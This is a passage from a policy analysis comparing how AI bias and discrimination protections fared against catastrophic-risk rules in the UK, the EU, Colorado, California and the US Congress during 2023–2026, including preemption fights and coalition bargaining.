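Starr added that a harm can weigh more heavily when it falls repeatedly on the same person. In his example, disabling one person for a year is worse for society than disabling 365 people for a day each. The hiring software's million rejections could likewise be one each for a million people or 50 each for 20,000 people who can't find work anywhere. A threshold based only on the number of rejections would not distinguish these cases.

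A good objection to applying traditional standards to AI is the lack of data on failures. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because they have records of many valves, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping control. Capability tests at least give some warning. Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that if nobody can estimate the risk for a particular use, the model shouldn't control a weapon or a power plant. That reply is persuasive for those uses, but less so for a model that companies release to the public for thousands of purposes.

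Khlaaf and Myers West's main complaint still applies to the newer rules. Legislators have decided which companies must write a framework, but SB 53 lets each company define its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, companies write their own criteria for accepting a risk but must justify them to the AI Office. Neither California nor the EU has said what probability of a catastrophe is too high. Starr wanted elected representatives to make that decision, but they have largely left it to companies.

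### Whether other laws cover the remaining harms

The best defense of narrow thresholds is that each should serve one purpose. Compute is a reasonable way to find models with new and dangerous abilities, but it is badly suited to finding biased hiring software, which can run on an ordinary laptop. Even if a law on frontier models covered discrimination, it would still miss the small vendor in the invented example. It would also give officials who specialize in biological weapons a subject that equality bodies know better. On this view, the EU Code is right to leave most discrimination to other laws.

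This defense holds only if another law covers the harm and places a duty on someone with the ability and information to prevent it. The duty must also be in force. CDT examined the laws the drafters named and found gaps in each.

| Law the drafters relied on | What it covers | Gap that CDT identified |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules for AI systems | High-risk uses, and some duties to disclose that AI is involved | Many products built on a powerful model fall outside both groups |
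| General Data Protection Regulation | Use of personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
| Digital Services Act | Risks to rights on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Many model developers don't run such a service |
| Digital Markets Act | The core services of the largest "gatekeeper" companies | It requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights |

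Hiring software meets these conditions better than most products do. The AI Act classifies it as high-risk, the vendor has to manage risks to applicants' rights, and anti-discrimination law already forbids employers to treat women worse. But CDT argues that when the vendor builds on another company's model, its duties wouldn't cover bias that originates in the model, because redesigning the software wouldn't change the model. This is probably overstated, since the vendor could test the results, add human review or buy a different model. Still, the vendor can't correct the training data, and under the March draft the model's developer didn't have to tell the vendor what measures it had taken to detect bias.

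The defense is weakest for general chatbots. Suppose a popular one advises women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. The high-risk rules may not apply, because the chatbot isn't hiring software. The Digital Services Act's duties to assess risks don't apply if its developer runs no large platform or search engine. Data protection law may not help, because the bias can appear even when the chatbot has no information about the user except her sex. Only the developer can correct the fault for everyone, but the Code requires it to assess the bias only if it judges the bias to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

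## How remits, money and enforcement dates are divided

Leaving discrimination to other laws protects people only if an agency is assigned to enforce those laws and has the money and a start date for doing so. The UK, the EU and Colorado each made a broad promise about AI harms and later had to decide who would do what, and when. In all three cases the present-harm agenda lost something, though not necessarily to the catastrophic-risk agenda.

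### The UK institute gives up bias

When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it made one team responsible for both present harms and catastrophic risk. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the team would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute was to test new models before and after their release, so it could have found a biased chatbot before the public used it.

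In February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves, so loss of control stayed within the remit.

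The new remit therefore doesn't separate present harms from future ones. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on fraud and sexual images of children, which are present harms. It gave up discrimination and speech, which are harder to describe as security problems.

Kyle (2025) defended the change in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, saying that the new name reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities it had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 launch press release, which listed bias first among the risks. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also reported that the institute's remit at the time of the change still included the wider effects of AI on society. Kyle could still be right about what the staff mostly did, since a press release can list a subject that gets little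 staff time. A count of the institute's tests and publications by subject, before and after the change, would show how much work it had done on bias and whether that amount fell.

He also argued that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through work on checking that AI is trustworthy and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination. This argument is reasonable for biased hiring software from a small vendor, which the institute was unlikely to test anyway. It is weaker for a leading company's chatbot, because supporting people who develop remedies doesn't give anyone access to the model before its release.

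Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, objected that the government had committed to tackling these harms through the AI Safety Institute. He told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

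Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, focused her criticism on the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and didn't mention bias. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate the dangers of using advanced models in defense, but feared that superficial tests would make the models look ready when they weren't. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry, whereas Kyle's statement described the institute's work as rooted in partnerships with AI companies. Someone worried about loss of control could also object to superficial tests, because they might miss a dangerous agent.

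The name change didn't bring more money at first. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025) allocates the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, which it describes as enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026, after security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, twice its planned annual budget, and £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

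The department's plan covers research programs, so it leaves out the regulators and equality bodies that handle discrimination, and Kyle's letter doesn't give the cost of the Fairness Innovation Challenge. These documents therefore don't show which agenda gets more public money overall. But the extra £120 million does show that lack of money can't explain why the institute still leaves out bias, since 5% of it (£6 million) could have paid for a team on bias without any cut to other work. A larger budget can't remove a conflict between the two agendas when the remit excludes one of them.

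Kyle could at least promise that one department would handle both subjects. The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, so it is harder to hold any one minister to that promise.

Of the three cases, this comes closest to one agenda gaining at the other's expense, since a single body kept loss of control in its remit and dropped bias. But Kyle cited national security, crime and economic growth as his reasons, and an earlier government had made the original promise. In the same week, the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, so wanting to stay close to Washington may have played a part. Safety researchers may have benefited from the decision to drop bias, but neither his letter nor his statement suggests that they asked for it.

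### The EU delays one set of rules and keeps the other

The EU AI Act covers both present harms and catastrophic risk. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the main duties for hiring software would have begun.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
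|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
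| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Some products will avoid the new duties for much longer than the 16-month delay. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling that version after the duties begin without meeting them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. The exemption existed before the Omnibus, but the delay extends it to products that enter the market during the extra 16 months.

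The hypothetical vendor that wrongly rejected a million applicants in two years would, at the same rate, wrongly reject about 667,000 more during the 16 months. The Act wouldn't have prevented all of those rejections, and employers who discriminate still break equality law. But the applicants would have to prove their cases without the documentation the Act would have required.

The Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that set out how vendors can meet their general duties, and governments were late in setting up the authorities to enforce those duties. There is good evidence for the second reason. Each country had to name a single point of contact by August 2025, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list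 in March 2026. Governments had named many other authorities by then, to judge by the title of CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, but naming an existing regulator doesn't give it staff who understand AI.

The rules for general-purpose models were less exposed to these problems. Developers could follow the EU's code of practice instead of waiting for the standards, and the Commission enforces the rules by itself. The main protections against present harms needed much more preparation by many more people, so they were easier to delay even if nobody in Brussels considered discrimination less important.

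Missing standards don't fully explain the length of the delay. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission had proposed that the start date for these systems depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final text sets December 2027 as the date, so vendors get the full 16 months even if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but fears about competitiveness also slowed the Act's implementation, according to a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 20 interviews and summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

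The catastrophic-risk rules took effect as scheduled, and the delay gave their advocates no new duty or budget. Those advocates still came out relatively better off, since companies now have to assess loss of control but not yet bias in hiring software. Someone who judges fairness by comparing the two agendas' progress could object to that outcome without blaming those advocates for it.

### What the present-harm agenda gained from the Omnibus

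The two new bans took effect on December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to apps designed to make such material, and to general image generators if it is a foreseeable, repeatable result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering or training the model to refuse. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

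These bans are a clear gain for the present-harm agenda, and they took nothing away from the catastrophic-risk agenda. They also help show which present harms are easier to regulate in a difficult political climate. Sexual deepfakes have obvious victims and almost no public defenders, and banning them doesn't require every employer in Europe to change how it hires.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for discrimination. To find out whether a program treats ethnic minorities worse, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law tightly restricts. The Act had allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias when nothing else would work. The Omnibus extends that permission to employers and other users of those systems, and to developers of other AI. But it explicitly does not require these checks, so the permission helps only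 if companies choose to look for bias.

### Staffing in Brussels and in national authorities

The best figures are for the European Commission's AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in answer to a parliamentary question that the office had more than 140 staff, with more than 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Politis reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027.

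Even this favored part of the Act is understaffed. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, but the two units would have only about 111 after the planned hiring. Still, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, only three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

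National figures are patchy, but those available look worse for work on present harms. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked nine Irish public bodies, including the human rights commission and the children's ombudsman, whether they had received extra money for their new powers under the AI Act. Seven said no and two didn't reply, according to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) cites a 2025 Belgian government agreement to cut the budget of Unia, the national equality body, by 25%, but also notes that some other countries have given their equality bodies wider mandates.

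National governments fund equality bodies such as Belgium's Unia, while the EU's own budget funds the AI Office, so the Belgian cut doesn't pay for the AI Office's new posts. The two agendas could compete for the same money only within one of those budgets.

The Omnibus makes that more likely inside the AI Office, because it extends the Office's exclusive supervision to many products that people use every day. These include AI systems built into the largest online platforms and chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model. A complaint that a popular chatbot gives women worse career advice may therefore go to the same office that investigates escaped agents. Managers will have to decide how many of the 40 new posts go to the compliance unit and how many to the safety unit.

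Deadlines may influence that decision. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against one of these products, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, but two weeks for an alert from the EU's scientific panel. An investigator handling both will probably start with the alert.

### Colorado's law and the laws on frontier models

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in May 2024. It required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed weakening the law.

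The start date of Colorado's 2024 AI law moved from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, and attempts to rewrite the law failed in two legislative sessions in 2025. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court. The US Justice Department joined the case, and a judge suspended enforcement, according to Enterprise DNA. On May 14, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which has broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

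DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement that companies using AI run a risk management program. Instead, the law gives people information and rights when AI helps make an important decision about them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this approach to the 1970 federal law on credit reports. The new law also applies more broadly in finance and health care and prevents companies from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination to others.

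The main change for a woman rejected by biased hiring software is that she now has to act first. The 2024 law required the vendor and the employer to look for the bias before she applied. The new law lets her get an explanation and ask for a person to review the decision, but she has to suspect that something went wrong. If the software unfairly rejects 10,000 women and 200 of them ask for a review, the other 9,800 gain nothing unless the reviews lead the employer to fix the software.

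PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) views the new law more favorably, arguing that it focuses on the real-world results of AI instead of the technology. That describes the law's provisions on explanations and reviews well enough, but discrimination is also a real-world result, and the legislature removed the duty to prevent it.

As of early December 2026, Colorado's new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Two and a half years after the state first acted, no company has had to follow the main rules of either version. The attorney general proposed detailed regulations in August and revised them on October 6. The revised draft kept the January date, but the attorney general promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making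 Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final regulations appear, or a formal grace period. EPIC and two consumer and children's groups have asked for stronger regulations.

State laws on the most capable models have moved faster, though they lost a similar duty along the way.

| | Colorado's law on AI decisions | State laws on frontier models |
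|---|---|---|
| Early version | 2024 law requiring reasonable care to prevent discrimination | California's SB 1047, requiring reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm |
| What happened to it | The legislature replaced it before it took effect | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| What replaced it | Explanations and human review | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 in California; January 1, 2027 in New York |
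| Who has to comply | Many employers, lenders, hospitals and software vendors | A small number of large AI developers |

In both cases, politicians rejected a duty to prevent harm and settled for a duty to disclose information. The weaker law on catastrophic risk took effect a year before the one on present harms, but its supporters didn't get the law they first wanted either.

The last row of the table probably explains much of the difference in speed. A law on frontier models imposes costs on a few companies, some of which already publish safety frameworks. Colorado's law affects businesses in nearly every industry, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups pressed for changes to the regulations in October. A legislator who supports both kinds of law equally would still find it easier to pass the one with fewer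 opponents.

Industry pressure and federal intervention therefore account for most of Colorado's loss, though the governor's doubts from the start also contributed. xAI's lawsuit is weak evidence of what safety groups wanted. Musk did sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he is only one executive, and xAI had a commercial reason to sue.

Other states show that legislatures can pass both kinds of law. According to AI Law Tracker, Illinois has a law on frontier models and another on AI in employment, which has been in effect since January 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October, Connecticut employers giving notice of large layoffs have had to disclose whether AI was involved. The two Illinois laws are some evidence against the idea that regulating frontier models uses up legislators' willingness to regulate AI.

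### Evidence that would implicate the win-win framing

The win-win framing could have contributed to these losses in two ways. A promise that one body or law would serve both agendas might have persuaded present-harm advocates to ask for less, such as a shared institute instead of an agency of their own. It might also have given officials an excuse to cut protection against discrimination, since they could claim that "safety" still covered it. Evidence of either would be found in documents or in what the people involved remember.

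| Case | Evidence that the framing contributed | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | In 2023, officials turned down a separate body or budget for bias because the institute would cover it, or campaigners stopped asking for one | Campaigners asked for a separate body throughout, and ministers refused for other reasons |
| EU delay | Negotiators defended the delay by saying that the rules for general-purpose models already protected people's rights | Negotiators discussed only standards, costs and readiness |
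| Colorado | Groups moved staff from defending the 2024 law to joint campaigns on AI safety | The groups defending the law kept the same staff and lost to stronger opponents |

The framing is most plausible as a cause in the UK. The government had made the shared promise itself, and Birtwistle's complaint suggests that his institute had relied on it. If the government had given work on bias to a separate agency in 2023, Kyle would have had to close that agency or cut its budget in public. Because bias was only one item in a broad remit, he could remove it while renaming the AI Safety Institute and telling reporters that its work wouldn't change. This suggests that the shared remit made the cut easier, but showing that it influenced the decision would require the government's internal papers.

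In the EU, the text of the Omnibus suggests the opposite. It justifies the delay by citing the state of the standards and the national authorities, and never argues that the rules for general-purpose models make up for the delay. But these official reasons were written after the bargaining ended, so records of the negotiations would be better evidence.

Colorado is a useful comparison because its legislature never combined the two agendas. The 2024 law was about discrimination, so nobody could quietly trade that subject for another within it. The law still lost its central duty, apparently because business opposition and a lawsuit were enough to weaken it without a win-win framing. Anyone who blames the framing for the losses in London or Brussels therefore has to show that similar pressures wouldn't have caused them anyway.

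## When common ground helps a coalition and when it hides a choice

The US fight over preemption is a better test than Colorado's experience, which can't show whether an alliance between the two agendas lasts under pressure. In the preemption fight, many of the same groups first joined to stop a bill and then, a year later, had to decide whether to accept one.

### Why blocking a law should be easier than writing one

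A group can oppose a bill just because it prefers existing law. A union worried about layoffs and a safety group worried about escaped AI agents can oppose the same bill without saying which problem matters more. This is the easiest kind of incompletely theorized agreement, since the parties only have to agree to oppose the bill. Groups that write a law together have to decide what goes into it and, if they trade one protection for another, what to give up. If this reasoning is right, common ground should work best for blocking a proposal and be harder to maintain when a coalition has to write a law or trade protections.

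A blocking coalition has a weakness too, because the other side can try to win over its members one group at a time with concessions. Suppose 60 of 100 senators oppose a provision of a bill and need 51 votes to remove it. Of the 60, 25 care mainly about children's safety, 20 about jobs and discrimination, and 15 about catastrophic risk. An exemption that satisfies any one of these groups leaves at most 45 opponents, so the provision survives. The opponents don't have to rank their concerns until the other side offers one group such an exemption.

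Bills also fail without any coalition against them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A bill's defeat is therefore weak evidence that an alliance worked. Better evidence is how the allies acted when someone offered some of them what they wanted.

### The defeat of the ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems.

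Opposition to the ban on state-level AI accountability laws was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties protested it (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The AFL-CIO and 29 other national labor organizations asked senators to remove it (Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*). Encode AI, which works on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk, signed a letter published by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Other signatories included Fairplay and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

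These groups didn't have to agree on what was wrong with the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes state legislators on federalism and infrastructure money, and Data & Society on landlords who use algorithms to set rents. Consumer and civil rights groups mentioned both discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks" in one sentence of a letter published by the National Consumer Law Center (2025). A coalition writing a law would have had to decide how much of the budget to give each.

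Supporters of the moratorium tried to split the opposition with exemptions. The House exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, partly so states could keep prosecuting people over child sexual abuse material. In late June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version that would spare some state laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn represents Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations.

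The offer failed. Common Sense Media (2025) complained that the senators had developed the new text "without our input" and urged the Senate to reject it, even though the exemptions were meant for causes like its own. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

That margin exaggerates how united the senators were, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once its defeat was clear. Many Republican opponents also cared more about states' powers than about either AI agenda. The moratorium was easy to oppose because it offered almost nothing in exchange for the state laws it would have suspended. The episode fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the coalition would reject a better offer.

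Preemption came back that fall as a proposed addition to the annual defense bill. Groups committed to civil rights and consumer protection opposed it in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), and Congress left it out of the final text in December.

### Two bargains for different parts of the coalition

By June 2026, supporters of preemption were offering much more in return. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn over a package that would override some state AI laws. In exchange, the White House would support age verification requirements, the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms do more to protect minors, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

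This package would have helped a teenager harmed by social media or a singer whose voice someone had cloned. None of the three named measures deals with biased hiring software or loss of control over AI, so people worried about those harms could only lose from the trade. How much they would lose depended on which state laws the package preempted. Blackburn's spokesperson said it would not preempt all laws on AI or child safety, but it could still preempt many of them.

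The other bargain was for people worried about catastrophic risk. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the draft whose thresholds and penalties resemble those of California's SB 53. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains why a safety advocate might want the draft. Charlie Bullock, who works at LawAI and focuses on catastrophic risk, called it the best federal framework proposed up to then for the most capable models.

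One reason was auditing. Illinois also requires outside audits, but the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and the law gives little detail on what a good audit involves. Bullock expects auditors in that system to compete for customers by being easy on them. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could license auditors, revoke their licenses and set rules on conflicts of interest. It would get $100 million a year.

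The draft would also let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the safety documents that companies publish. California's law has no such standards, and Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with the law by publishing a cursory framework even though Musk often warns that AI could destroy humanity.

The draft also had provisions for workers. It would require employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor, and to estimate the share of job losses due to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

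The concession was a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The freeze would not apply to laws on how people use AI or to general laws, such as those against discrimination. Bullock doubts that courts would separate development from use so neatly. He points to *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did so.

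A court could treat hiring software the same way. Suppose a state bans the sale of biased hiring models, and a vendor can fix the bias only by retraining its model. The law regulates sales, but complying with it would require the vendor to change how it develops the model, so the vendor could argue that federal law preempts the state law. An ordinary sex discrimination claim against the employer would probably survive.

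Bullock expects the freeze to cover Texas's ban on developing AI intended to make child sexual abuse material, California's rule on disclosing training data and Colorado's replacement law. Some state laws on children's use of chatbots might be covered too. Other warnings were probably exaggerated. In May, before the text was public, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) listed a Massachusetts law against deepfake revenge porn among those at risk, but that law punishes people for what they do with images, and the draft would have let states keep regulating such conduct.

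### Who refused the Great American AI Act

Most of the coalition rejected the draft. Despite the layoff notices, the leaders of two unions answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable". Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, opposed the draft because it left out many issues, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026).

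On June 18, more than 130 signatories sent Congress a joint letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signatories included AI Now, Common Sense Media, several unions, musicians' groups and the Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses on catastrophic risk. They conceded that some of the draft was worthwhile but called preemption its heart and the rest "wrapping". One paragraph of the letter lists chatbots that encouraged suicide, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks, biological weapons and biased hiring without ranking them.

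The safety groups' refusal is the most interesting because the draft offered them the most. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that state laws did far more for child safety and consumers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake".

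Steinhauser's answer may reflect solidarity with the present-harm agenda, but safety groups also had good reasons to reject the bargain even if they cared only about their own issue. Bullock argues that the freeze would have blocked stronger state laws on advanced AI through 2029, just as the risks were growing, and that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass such laws. He also thought it politically senseless to override popular child safety laws in exchange for a bill that did nothing for children.

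Bullock also predicted that a narrower draft would change the safety groups' minds. If it displaced only the three state laws on frontier models and replaced them with a stronger federal version, he expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community to support it or stay neutral. He thought many of the child-safety advocates who opposed the draft would do the same.

### The narrower bill

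The sponsors tried something close to that on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the draft's provisions on advanced AI and narrows its preemption. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Coverage depends partly on a company's spending on AI research and development, which should help cover start-ups that earn little but train powerful models.

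Safety advocates were much more positive this time. In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, Bullock calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, calls it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Anton Leicht, who had warned that broad alliances could stop safety groups from making such deals, thought this one was worth pursuing. Trahan's office chose the quotes, so they don't show how typical these views were. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* was less favorable because the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation.

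| Proposal | What it offered | What it put at risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn–Cruz revision, June 2025 | Exemptions for some child-safety and likeness laws | Most other state AI laws, for five years | Common Sense Media refused, Blackburn withdrew and the Senate removed the moratorium |
| White House–Blackburn talks, June 2026 | Child-safety, likeness and age-verification rules | Some state AI laws, not yet specified | No law before the November elections |
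| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, licensed auditors and layoff notices | State laws on developing AI models, for three years | Unions, civil rights groups, child-safety groups and some safety groups refused |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | A narrower set of state laws on advanced AI | Encode AI, Bullock and others praised it; Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected |

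Trahan's list quotes no union or civil rights organization, but this may be weak evidence of the split that the hypothesis predicts, in which safety groups move toward a deal and leave their allies behind. The narrower preemption also returned much of what those allies had been defending, so the safety groups' praise for the bill may have done those allies little harm. Workers did lose something, because the sponsors' announcement doesn't mention layoff notices. The clearest test would be a vote on a bill that gave safety groups what they wanted and still displaced laws on hiring or children, and Congress hasn't held one.

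The fight produced one positive demand that nearly everyone in the coalition could support. The AFL-CIO, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, mostly from labor, asked for federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" in a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute. The signatories of the June letter wanted the same thing. A federal floor sets minimum protections and lets states add to them. It appeals to a broad coalition because nobody has to give up a state law to get it. But agreeing on a floor doesn't settle which protections it should include, and Congress could limit it to rules on catastrophic risk.

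### After the November 2026 elections

Congress had passed none of these bargains by the elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, which would have done little for either agenda. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate AI safety bill.

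Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027. This should make it easier to pass AI laws without preemption, but President Trump can still veto them. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to favor lighter regulation. The White House has repeatedly sought preemption, so it may ask for it again in exchange for Trump's signature.

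Some members of both parties are trying to avoid that trade. On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, the Republican, wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. The bill would focus on the most advanced models, and states could still regulate hiring software and chatbots.

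Other Democrats have kept the two agendas in separate bills. On the same day in October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Separate bills let each side keep its own terms, but the bills still compete for committee time, and the president can sign one and veto the other.

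### The coalitions behind SB 1047 and SB 53

California shows that a mixed coalition can write a law as well as block one, though it had to settle for less than it wanted. The sponsors of SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic harm, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on inequality and corporate power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk also backed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, prominent investors and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

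Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting in part that it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. A present-harm advocate could have raised the same objection. But advocates who welcomed his reasoning gained little from it, because the veto created no new rights for people such as rejected job applicants.

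SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, had a similar group of sponsors. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The text and the opposition changed more. The new bill replaced the duty to prevent catastrophic harm with disclosure requirements, and Anthropic endorsed it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had campaigned against SB 1047, co-led the expert group whose report shaped the new bill.

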